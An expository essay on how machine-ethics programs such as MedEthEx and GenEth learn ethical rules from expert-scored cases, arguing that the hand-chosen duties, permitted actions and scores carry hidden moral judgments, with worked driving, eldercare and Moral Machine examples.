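# Hand-designed case features as hidden moral choices in systems that learn ethical principles

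## How a judged case becomes a row of numbers

A principle-induction system is a program that learns an explicit ethical rule from cases for which human experts have supplied the right answer. Such programs belong to machine ethics, which studies how machines could take ethical considerations into account when they act or give advice. Two early and well-known examples are MedEthEx (2006), a medical-ethics advisor, and GenEth (2014), a more general program. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built both, working with Chris Armen on MedEthEx.

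Such a program produces a short rule that a person can read, which is much of its appeal. Before it can learn from a case, people decide which aspects of the situation matter morally. They then write down, as a small whole number, how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty. The program learns only from those numbers, not from the case as someone would tell it. A reader may therefore ask how many of the moral decisions people have already made by then, and whether the finished rule shows this.

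### Ross's duties and the missing rule

The moral theory behind both programs comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross. *The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) argues against deriving all of morality from a single principle, such as the utilitarian principle of producing as much good as possible. It also rejects Kant's view that some duties allow no exceptions. In Ross's example, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if doing so would let him help the victims of a serious accident. A utilitarian would explain this by the greater good that results. Ross says that two duties apply, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that relieving distress is "more of a duty" in these circumstances.

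Ross called a duty prima facie if it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. A promise still counts for something even when the duty to help accident victims outweighs it. He apologised for the Latin because it suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false, whereas he meant a real fact about the situation. He used "duty proper" for what a person ought to do, all things considered.

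Ross listed seven prima facie duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". Later in the book he included justice and self-improvement under beneficence, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five duties.

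Ross had much less to say about what to do when the duties conflict. He thought that not harming people is generally more binding than doing them good, and that promises, debts of gratitude and the repair of past wrongs carry a good deal of weight. He saw no other general rules, and quoted Aristotle's line that "The decision rests with perception." He added that this perception is "highly fallible" but is the only guide there is. He defended this position by pointing out that a utilitarian who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure also has only an opinion to go on. Many readers were not satisfied. John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no criteria for weighing them is "half a conception", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this remark to Ross.

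Anderson, Anderson and Armen, who built MedEthEx, shared the complaint. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), they accepted the idea of several competing duties but feared that intuition would "let you rationalize doing whatever you feel like doing". They held that an acceptable theory must be consistent and practical, cover every dilemma, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They had already written a program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham, which multiplied estimates of pleasure by their likelihood and picked the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was easy, but the theory behind it can recommend killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Ross's theory fitted people's intuitions but gave a programmer nothing to compute.

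Anderson and Anderson (2015) write in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that Ross's followers, who defend prima facie duties, have given no principles for settling conflicts between them, but hold that in particular cases it is intuitively obvious which duty should prevail. The plan is therefore to collect these obvious cases and let a machine search for a rule that fits them all. If the rule gives a wrong answer in a new case, the ethicist adds that case and the machine searches again. This method is modeled on Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a thinker goes back and forth between principles and particular judgments, revising each in light of the other.

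This plan still relies on intuition. The ethicist uses it in advance to judge the training cases, whereas Ross's agent uses it on the dilemma he faces.

MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and a health professional must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program learned its rule from four such cases, with scores from −2 to +2 on three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. GenEth has no built-in dilemma or duties. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, then example cases, and the list of duties grows as the cases come in. Anderson and Anderson (2014) reported using GenEth for reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. A journal version of the paper followed in 2018.

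### From features to a principle

In GenEth, a feature is a morally relevant aspect of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer gives the degree to which the feature is present in the action (positive) or absent from it (negative).

Each feature has a corresponding duty, either to maximise the feature or to minimise it. A second integer, the score, gives the degree to which the action satisfies or violates that duty. The score equals the feature's number if the duty is to maximise, and the negative of that number if the duty is to minimise. For example, an action with harm at 2 scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.

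An action is then a tuple (an ordered list) of scores. Anderson and Anderson hold that, for ethical purposes, actions are "characterized solely by the degrees of presence or absence" of their relevant features.

A judged case consists of two scored actions and the experts' verdict on which is ethically preferable. For each duty, GenEth subtracts the other action's score from the preferable action's score. The result is called the duty difference, written Δ, and the program stores the case as a tuple of these differences. It also creates a negative case by reversing the subtraction.

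The last term is the principle, the rule that GenEth learns. It takes two actions, a₁ and a₂, and returns "true" if a₁ is preferable. For n duties and m clauses it has this form:

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙₘ)

Each bracket is a clause, and each v is a lower bound, the smallest duty difference the clause allows. An action only needs to meet every bound in one clause. By design, the formula does not add a gain on one duty to a loss on another, because the Andersons had argued earlier that a simple weighted sum cannot capture how duties relate to each other.

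### A drifting driver

The published example for GenEth is a car with an automated control that could take over from the driver. The question is whether it should do so when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Anderson and Anderson use five features: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. Each feature has a corresponding duty to maximise it.

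Their Case 2 takes one sentence to describe. The driver has been going in and out of the lane, and there are no objects discernible ahead. The verdict is that the control should take over. The scores are these:

| Duty to maximise | Take control | Do not take control | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of collision | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Staying in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect for driver autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
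| Keeping within speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevention of imminent harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive case is therefore (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), and the mirrored negative case is (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). The mirrored case adds no moral judgment, because if taking control is preferable to leaving the driver alone, the reverse is not true. But the program still needs a negative example, because without one, a rule that makes every action preferable to every other would fit the data perfectly.

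The row omits much of what one might want to know about this driver, and the sentence omits most of it too, including why the car drifts and whether anyone is in the next lane. The description fits a drowsy driver on a busy road and a driver fiddling with the radio on an empty one equally well, and both get the same numbers unless an ethicist decides to score them differently.

The final zero means that the two actions tie on preventing harm, though many people would say that the reason to keep a car in its lane is that drifting cars hit people. In the published walk-through of the learning process, Case 2 has only three values, (0, 2, −2). The ethicist adds features for the speed limit and harm to persons only with Case 3, in which the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital.

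Even the direction of a duty seems to need a human decision, although the Andersons describe it as an inference from the verdict. Their test is to maximise a feature that is present in the preferable action or absent from the other one, and to minimise it in the reverse situation. In Case 2 alone, respect for autonomy is absent from the preferable action (−1) and present in the other (+1), so the test, read literally, yields a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy, which nobody wants. The published run avoids this because Case 1, where the right answer is to leave the driver alone, came earlier and had already set the duty to maximise. For collision in Case 1, the test yields duties both to maximise and to minimise, since both actions score 1. The Andersons also remark that duties to maximise all five features "seem most appropriate", and this judgment probably fixed the directions.

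### How the program learns a rule

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that defines a relation, given positive and negative examples of it. The rule has to be complete, meaning it returns true for every positive example, and consistent, meaning it returns true for no negative one. The Andersons chose this technique partly because agreed ethical cases are scarce and statistical methods tend to need many examples. They also wanted a result that people could read. Support vector machines, the main alternative they considered, can handle complicated relations between duties, but the Andersons rated the explanatory power of the resulting models as "next to nil".

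In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. The verdict is to leave the driver in control. Each action is scored on collision, lane and autonomy, in that order, so taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and not taking control scores (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse subtraction gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2). The search starts with a rule loose enough to cover every case and then tightens it.

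Scores so far run from −1 to 1, so differences can run from −2 to 2. The starting rule sets every lower bound to the minimum, (−2, −2, −2), so both examples pass. GenEth then raises bounds until the negative example fails. Raising the autonomy bound one step, to −1, is enough, because the negative example's difference on autonomy is −2 and the positive example's is 2. The rule after Case 1 is (−2, −2, −1), which means that an action is preferable if its difference on respect for driver autonomy is at least −1. The bounds on collision and lane are still at the minimum, so they exclude nothing.

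This rule gets Case 2 backwards. Taking control has an autonomy difference of −2 in that case and fails the rule, while the mirrored case has +2 and passes. So GenEth starts again from (−2, −2, −2), now with four examples to sort. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 removes the mirror of Case 1, and raising the lane bound to −1 removes the mirror of Case 2. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), covers Case 1 and no negative cases, but it no longer covers Case 2, again because of the −2 on autonomy.

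When tightening a clause loses a positive case, GenEth adds another clause to recover it. The new clause also begins at (−2, −2, −2), and the program raises its lane bound. At −1 the mirror of Case 2 drops out, but the mirror of Case 1, with a lane difference of 0, still passes. It passes at 0 too. At 1 it fails, and Case 2, with a lane difference of 2, remains. The new clause is (−2, 1, −2), and the whole rule after two cases is ((−2, −1, −1), (−2, 1, −2)):

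(Δ staying in lane ≥ −1 and Δ respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1) or Δ staying in lane ≥ 1

Checking it against the four examples is quick:

| Example | Differences | Lane-and-autonomy clause | Lane-only clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (0, 0, 2) | covered | not covered |
| Case 2 | (0, 2, −2) | not covered | covered |
| Mirror of Case 1 | (0, 0, −2) | not covered | not covered |
| Mirror of Case 2 | (0, −2, 2) | not covered | not covered |

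The lane-only clause places no condition on autonomy. GenEth learned it from a single verdict about a drifting driver, yet it lets any gain in lane-keeping, even of one step, justify any loss of autonomy that the scale can express. Anderson and Anderson accept generalizing this far. They want the most general rule that fits, treat its answers in untested cases as provisional, and expect further cases to refine it. The further cases did not refine this clause, which remains unchanged among the five that GenEth learned from all six published cases.

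Suppose the ethicist had already had harm to persons on the list when Case 2 came up, and had scored it 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver alone. The description and verdict would be the same, but the case would become (0, 2, −2, 0, 2). A clause requiring a harm difference of at least 1 would then fit the first two cases as well as the lane clause does, and the order in which GenEth tried the bounds would determine which clause it produced. The harm clause would let the car take over to protect people, while the lane clause lets it take over to stay in its lane. With the published scores, the harm clause is impossible because Case 2 and its mirror both have a harm difference of 0, so no bound on harm can distinguish them.

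### Two charges

Critics can make two objections to a system of this kind, and the two are easily confused. One is about where the moral judgment lies, and the other is about whether anyone can find out the reasons for it.

The charge of hidden judgment is that contestable moral judgments, ones that informed people could reasonably dispute on moral grounds, have moved into the representation. The representation is everything that has to be in place before learning starts, including the features, the scales and the format of a case. Before GenEth compared any cases, an ethicist decided to treat drifting as a matter of lane-keeping, with no harm to persons at stake. That was a moral decision, and someone who looks only at the rule to learn what ethics the car follows could miss it.

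The Andersons openly stated in 2011 that ethicists' intuitions provided both the degrees of satisfaction or violation and the preferable actions, as quoted in Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). The training program for MedEthEx likewise has the same expert enter the level of each duty and then the correct action. There is no independent check on the scores, so an expert who is already sure that the control should take over can, without being dishonest, score the case in a way that produces that answer.

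Hooker and Kim draw the harsher conclusion that machine ethics should not rest on intuition at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details swayed people's intuitions, and they argue that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about professionals is thin because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the survey they rely on examined whether ethicists act according to their beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions.

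Hooker and Kim also imagine a company that could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a program that added up scores. But GenEth's rule has only lower bounds, so a clause can give autonomy priority at any level of benefit without needing a large number. Somebody must still decide whether ten thousand small benefits deserve a higher score than one, and the learned bounds can't settle that.

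In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson say that, "to minimize bias", they build in only the existence of features, degrees and duties, and leave the particulars to each domain. That is a fair description of GenEth before it is given any cases. But this openness does little to prevent bias afterwards, because an ethicist has to fill in the particulars before GenEth can learn from a case.

The published evaluation doesn't settle the matter either. Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about dilemmas in the four domains, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112, about 85%, and 60% of the questions were cases from the training set. Those are respectable figures for the verdicts, but they don't test the duty scores, because the ethicists read the dilemmas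 in words and were asked only to choose an action. The Andersons thought that agreement would rise if they reworded the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". If so, some of the disagreement probably came from ethicists who found different features in the same story.

Opacity here means that an affected person or a reviewer cannot find out the reasons for an output or a score. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows the scholar Jenna Burrell in tying opacity to users as well as to systems, so a system that is understandable in principle can still be opaque in practice to the people who have to deal with it. GenEth's rule is not opaque in either way, at least to a reader who knows what the duties mean. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can explain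 a decision by stating how two options compared on each feature and then citing the part of the principle that decided between them. It can also trace a clause back to the training case it came from.

A driver who asks why the car took over can therefore get an exact answer. The difference on staying in lane was 2, and the clause requires at least 1. If the driver then asks why preventing harm counted for nothing, the only answer is that both actions scored 0 on it, because GenEth's schema has no place to record the reason for a score. The moral judgment has moved from the rule into the scores, and the opacity has moved with it.

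The charges need separate answers because either can be true without the other. If an ethicist wrote a paragraph of reasons next to every score in Case 2, the driver would know why harm got a zero but could still think it was the wrong number. The scores for staying in lane also have no written reasons, but hardly anyone would dispute that a car that leaves its lane does worse on that duty than one that stays in it.

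## Choosing which duties count

An ethicist can score an action only on the duties listed, so someone has to draw up the list first. Ross meant his list for moral life in general, while the Andersons' programs use more specialised ones. For MedEthEx, the Andersons and Armen used three of the four duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. An ethicist working with GenEth drew up a list for assisted driving and another for a robot that helps an elderly person, described in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018).

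| List | Duties |
|---|---|
| Ross | fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, non-maleficence |
| Beauchamp and Childress | beneficence, non-maleficence, justice, respect for autonomy |
| MedEthEx | beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy |
| Assisted driving | prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep within the speed limit, prevent imminent harm to persons |
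| Eldercare robot | honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy, prevent persistent immobility |

### The reasons for the lists

Anderson and colleagues gave five reasons for starting from Beauchamp and Childress. Four duties are easier to manage than seven, and one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health workers usually have the information to judge whether a duty is involved and how strongly. Biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields do, and medicine has a pressing need for ethical advice. These are sensible reasons for picking a first project, but they don't show that Ross's other duties don't apply to doctors and patients. If a doctor promised a patient that she wouldn't bring up the operation again, MedEthEx has no way to record the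 promise.

The team left justice for future research. They noted that people in other fields disagree about what is just, and hoped that bioethicists might agree. This fits the Andersons' general view that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. The policy is cautious, but it means a duty can be left off the list for being controversial, however much it matters to the patient.

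A man might refuse treatment because he can't afford it. Anderson and colleagues count a lack of funds as an external constraint, so they would not consider his decision fully autonomous. If refusing will harm him, MedEthEx's advice is to try again to change his mind. The advice does not depend on whether it is fair that he can't afford the treatment.

Anderson and Anderson (2009), in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, defend choosing duties to suit the field. Business, journalism, law and sport may each need their own set, and people can add a duty that proves necessary or remove one that proves redundant. Their own example of conflicting duties shows how much the choice of set matters. Someone has promised to clean his elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks for a lift and reminds him that he owes her a favour. The promise falls under fidelity and the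 favour under gratitude, and MedEthEx's list includes neither duty. With that list, the decision depends mostly on which errand would do more good. In the same article, the Andersons acknowledge that they had assumed a particular set of duties and say they plan to drop that assumption, a plan that led to GenEth.

For assisted driving, Anderson and Anderson say the five features "might be" involved, but don't argue for them. Two of the five are traffic rules. The driver is the only person whose autonomy counts.

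The eldercare list has a clearer rationale. According to Liao and colleagues, its seven duties are those needed to drive the robot's specified actions. The six actions are charging its battery, reminding the patient to take medication, engaging a patient who has been still for too long, warning the patient that it will notify an overseer, notifying the overseer, and returning to a position where it waits for tasks. So the designers settled the robot's job first and then chose duties to fit it.

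That explains why maintaining readiness is on the list, although few people would call it a moral duty. The Andersons reasonably answer that even basic system choices can have an ethical side. A robot with a flat battery can't bring anyone their medicine. But this is a reason to value a charged battery for how it helps the patient. Once readiness is a separate duty, a clause of the learned rule can require it without mentioning the patient.

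The job also affects which duties are left out. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) ask how a robot caregiver should balance safety, privacy and respect for autonomy. Both Andersons are among the authors. Yet the eldercare list has no duty of privacy, even though one of the robot's six actions is to report on the patient to someone else.

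People who live with such robots might write a different list. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) compares the views of care-home residents with those of other groups. All the groups put the residents' autonomy ahead of care when a resident refuses therapy, but every group except the residents stressed that the robot should first try to motivate the resident to take part. The residents also wanted a say in which of the robot's services they would use. The study classes this as individuality, a value that isn't among the robot's seven duties.

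### Two permitted actions

Designers also decide which actions the program may compare. In MedEthEx, the two actions are accepting a patient's refusal of treatment and trying again to persuade the patient. Anderson and colleagues left −2 out of the scale for respect for autonomy because the dilemma never involves forcing treatment on anyone. Few people would object to ruling out forced treatment for a competent adult, but this is still a moral rule that holds in every MedEthEx case, and the program didn't learn it.

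Other omissions are easier to dispute. In one training case, a patient with a virus that must run its course has heard untrue rumours that a drug is unsafe, so he refuses it, although it would relieve some of his symptoms. The verdict is to accept his decision, since so little good is at stake. Many doctors would want to tell him that the rumours are false and then leave the choice to him. But the only actions available are accepting his decision and trying again, and correcting him presumably counts as trying again, so the verdict rules it out along with pressing him. In another case, a doctor believes that a patient is refusing surgery to remove a facial growth because of depression, but offering help with the depression isn't an option either.

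In the driving dilemma, the car either takes control or does nothing. An alarm or a vibrating steering wheel might be enough for the drifting driver in Case 2. If the warning worked, it would score as well as taking control on staying in lane and as well as doing nothing on autonomy, leaving no conflict to resolve. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that the set of actions in this example is "circumscribed". The eldercare robot, by contrast, warns the patient before it notifies an overseer.

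A learned rule can rank any number of actions by comparing them two at a time, so a designer could later add sounding an alarm as an option. But the rule would still be learned from the verdicts of an ethicist who could choose only between taking the wheel and staying silent.

### A person in the lane

After the lane change in Case 1 and the drifting driver in Case 2, GenEth received four more driving cases. In Case 3 the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the verdict is to leave the driver in control. In the other three, the verdict is that the car should take over. In Case 4 the driver, who is alone in the car, starts to brake for a bale of hay, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. In Case 5 the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, and in Case 6 the driver is heading for a person and hasn't begun to brake.

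From all six cases GenEth produced the following principle. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these five clauses:

- Δ staying in lane ≥ 1
- Δ prevention of collision ≥ 1
- Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1
- Δ keeping within speed limit ≥ 1 and Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1
- Δ staying in lane ≥ −1 and Δ respect for driver autonomy ≥ −1 and Δ keeping within speed limit ≥ −1 and Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1

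Now suppose that a person is standing in the road and the driver is already swerving clear, into an empty lane. Taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the person. In Case 6, which also has a person in front of the car, the ethicist scored both actions 0 on collision and gave harm a 1 or a −1. Scoring the new case the same way gives these numbers:

| Duty to maximise | Take control | Leave the driver | Δ for taking control | Δ for leaving the driver |
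|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Respect for driver autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Keeping within speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevention of imminent harm | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Taking control meets the lane clause, with a difference of 2 on staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone meets the harm clause, with a difference of 2 on preventing harm, so each action is preferable to the other. This is still true with the most extreme harm scores on the scale, −2 and 2, because the lane clause has no condition on harm.

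Awad, Anderson and colleagues give a formal rule for such results. If each action is preferred to the other under a different clause, neither counts as preferable, and the principle offers no ethical justification for choosing between them. This rule removes the contradiction, but it leaves running a person over tied with letting the driver steer around them.

The tie arises because GenEth lists a traffic rule as a duty alongside preventing harm. This treats staying in lane as valuable in itself, apart from any harm it prevents. The six cases never show what happens when lane-keeping conflicts with safety, because the two actions differ on lane-keeping only in Case 2, where the ethicist scored them equally on harm.

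Case 1 nearly exposed the problem. The ethicist scored both actions −1 on staying in lane, as if the automated control would also have left the lane to avoid the object ahead. If taking control had scored 1 instead, the differences for leaving the driver alone would have been 0 on collision, −2 on lane and 2 on autonomy. These are the same differences as in the reversed Case 2, which the rule has to reject. The ethicist would then have had to find another difference between a driver avoiding an object and a driver drifting.

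Removing the duty of staying in lane and giving Case 2 a harm difference of 2 in favour of taking control avoids the tie. The lane clause disappears, and the last of the other four clauses loses its lane condition. Those four clauses still give the right answer in all six cases and reject all six reversals. For the person in the road, leaving the driver alone now meets the harm clause, while taking control meets no clause.

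The published list's harm feature covers only imminent harm, and drifting on a clear road isn't an imminent danger to anyone. Lane-keeping in Case 2 can therefore fairly be read as standing for smaller and more distant risks, and someone could defend the list on that basis. But a feature that stands for a small risk shouldn't be able to count as much as hitting someone.

### What more cases can fix

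Anderson and Anderson reply that the principle comes from relatively few cases and doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and that more cases would probably refine it.

For the swerving driver, this works. Suppose the ethicist enters the example as Case 7, with the verdict that the car should leave the driver in control. GenEth must then reject the reversed example, (0, 2, −2, 0, −2), while still accepting Case 2, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The two differ only on harm, so any clause that separates them needs a bound on harm. Raising that bound step by step from its minimum turns the lane clause into this:

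Δ staying in lane ≥ 1 and Δ prevention of imminent harm ≥ −1

The speed clause already has this form, because in Case 3 the speed limit conflicted with getting a passenger to hospital. The speed limit is a traffic rule too, and one well-chosen case was enough to restrict its force.

The repair still leaves a tie when taking control keeps the car in its lane and is only one step worse on harm, because taking control meets the new clause and leaving the driver alone meets the harm clause. Another case could fix that. The collision clause has no condition on harm, and the Andersons describe collisions as damage to vehicles, so a takeover that prevents damage to the car but injures a cyclist would produce the same kind of tie and need its own case.

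GenEth can help the ethicist find such cases by suggesting what type of case might refine the principle further. The published evaluation did not reveal this one, because none of its eight driving questions set lane-keeping against harm to a person. Six were the training cases, and the other two were about a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit and a lone driver braking for a bale of hay.

Adding cases helps much less with removing a duty that shouldn't be on the list. GenEth requires a change to the representation when two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, and the change always adds a feature or widens a scale. An unnecessary duty can't cause such a clash, because an extra column of numbers can only add differences between cases. The ethicist can delete a feature by hand, but the cases won't show that a deletion is needed.

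### Asking for equal treatment

Research on self-driving cars gives some evidence of how far the choice of features and options affects the result. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built a website that showed visitors accidents a self-driving car could not avoid. Each accident had two possible outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the better one. The scenarios varied nine factors:

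- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or old
- legal crossing or jaywalking
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

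Visitors could not say that the car should ignore one of these factors. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered, with 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain. They asked about one factor at a time and randomly assigned people to one of two versions. In the first, 1,129 people had to choose which group the car should kill. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. The other 1,223 people could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for men and women.

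In a further study of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

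People who want a car to ignore gender cannot express that view by choosing whether a man or a woman dies in a single accident, because the view is about what belongs on the list of features.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team pointed out that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the estimated preference for the young would have vanished. The team also objected to Bigman and Gray's original wording, which used "kill" in the first two options but not in the third. An equally accurate third option would have the car indiscriminately kill children and elderly people. The rewording in the second study had already cut support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

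The team also let visitors adjust a slider for each factor after judging 13 accidents, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment of both groups. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally stayed strong. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality. Users also mostly wanted equal treatment across social status, although as a group they had favoured high-status characters in the accidents. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have pulled some answers away from the midpoint. The pattern was much the same when the team counted only the sliders that users had moved.

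Later work suggests that the details of the equal option also matter. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "treat equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. They replaced it with three concrete instructions: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of their 102 participants saw every instruction in dilemmas about gender, social status and age. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

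The differences between the dilemmas were larger. Participants chose an impartial option about 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77% and then 61% had wanted equal treatment of young and old. The later study had a small sample, and the questions differed enough to make a direct comparison difficult. Still, people wanted to ignore gender under every wording, while their answers on age seem to depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

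### Gender in a learned rule

Awad, Anderson and colleagues fed Moral Machine dilemmas to the kind of learning program that GenEth uses. They selected 16 and listed six duties, which were to maximise the number of persons, females, adults, law-abiding people, males and young people spared. To show how the method works, they first wrote the verdicts themselves, following the policy "Spare legal adults and most children". The policy doesn't mention gender, but every one of the three clauses that the program learned sets a bound on the number of males or females spared. It didn't need to. A rule with two clauses fits all 16 verdicts and their reversals:

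Δ young ≥ 1 or (Δ law-abiding ≥ 1 and Δ young ≥ 0)

They then used the majority verdicts of real visitors, from about 15,500 responses by some 1,200 people. In all 16 dilemmas the majority spared the people who were crossing legally, so a single bound on law-abiding people spared is enough to fit every verdict. The program instead learned two clauses, one with a bound on females and the other with a bound on males. Someone reading the rule could easily conclude that the public wanted the car to take gender into account, but these verdicts don't support that conclusion.

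The published rule fits the examples, which is what the program was designed to achieve. But the program could set bounds on gender only because the researchers had listed males and females among the duties. They didn't defend gender as a factor, though they noted that one reason to include it is to make the scenarios more like real traffic. They also acknowledged that their approach has no mechanism for choosing features, and that the choice is often biased and can strongly affect the outcome.

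## Scoring how far an action satisfies or violates a duty

After choosing the duties and the two actions, an ethicist has to say how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues published what every score means:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | likely to prevent severe harm to the patient | likely to improve the patient's quality of life a lot | does as the patient wishes, believing the decision is fully autonomous |
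| +1 | likely to prevent some harm | likely to improve it somewhat | does as the patient wishes, believing the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | unlikely to cause or prevent harm | neither action is likely to improve it | not used |
| −1 | likely to cause some preventable harm | the other action would likely have improved it somewhat | tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | likely to cause severe preventable harm | the other action would likely have improved it a lot | not used |

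Publishing these definitions was good practice, because a doctor who disagrees with a score can use the wording to argue against it. But the wording also settles some moral questions that ethicists dispute.

### Severity and likelihood in one number

Anderson and colleagues explain that they "initially" combine a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level, but they give no formula. The ethicist therefore decides whether ten years of mild pain are as bad as a month of agony, and records only the resulting level. The definitions for non-maleficence mention only harm to the patient, so if his infection is contagious, the score omits the risk to his family.

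MedEthEx's score for a duty also has to reflect likelihood, but its definitions use only the word "likely". Jeremy, the team's earlier utilitarian program, asked separately how likely each pleasure was and multiplied by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Suppose an untreated infection has a one-in-five chance of killing the patient. His death isn't likely, so on a literal reading of MedEthEx's definitions both actions score 0 on non-maleficence, as if nothing were at stake. An ethicist could read the definition loosely and enter 1 and −1, but then the case would get the same scores as one with a near-certain minor harm.

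Anderson and Anderson later gave a reason for keeping likelihood out of the rule. In their 2014 paper on GenEth, they call time and probability "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature without being features themselves. They would leave both to the part of the system that calculates the current values. This keeps the principle short, but it doesn't specify how large a risk of death justifies pressing a patient.

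### Letting harm happen

When a doctor accepts a patient's refusal of antibiotics, MedEthEx scores the action −2 on non-maleficence. The doctor didn't cause the infection, but MedEthEx's definitions count allowing a preventable harm as causing it. Ross's duty was not to harm others, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing him. MedEthEx's scale can't record the difference between causing a harm and allowing it.

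This is hard to reconcile with the team's explanation of Ross. Anderson and colleagues say that non-maleficence is stronger than beneficence, which accounts for the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. But if letting people die also violates non-maleficence, then refusing to kill the one violates it too, with five victims, and the ranking of the two duties would no longer explain the intuition. The problem doesn't arise in MedEthEx because the team wrote the scale for a single medical dilemma in which nobody kills anyone, but its non-maleficence column still measures something broader than Ross's duty.

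An action violates beneficence when the other action would have done more good, so the score for accepting a refusal depends on the treatment the patient turned down. That makes sense for comparing two actions, but the score doesn't describe the action on its own. It also makes one action's beneficence score the negative of the other's. In the four training cases, the same is true of the scores for non-maleficence.

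Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases, from three degrees of preventable harm, three degrees of possible benefit and two kinds of refusal (3 × 3 × 2). Trying again is never the more harmful action in these cases. Yet patients often refuse chemotherapy because it would make them very ill. The ethicist would have to weigh that harm against the benefit mentally and score the difference.

### What makes a refusal fully autonomous

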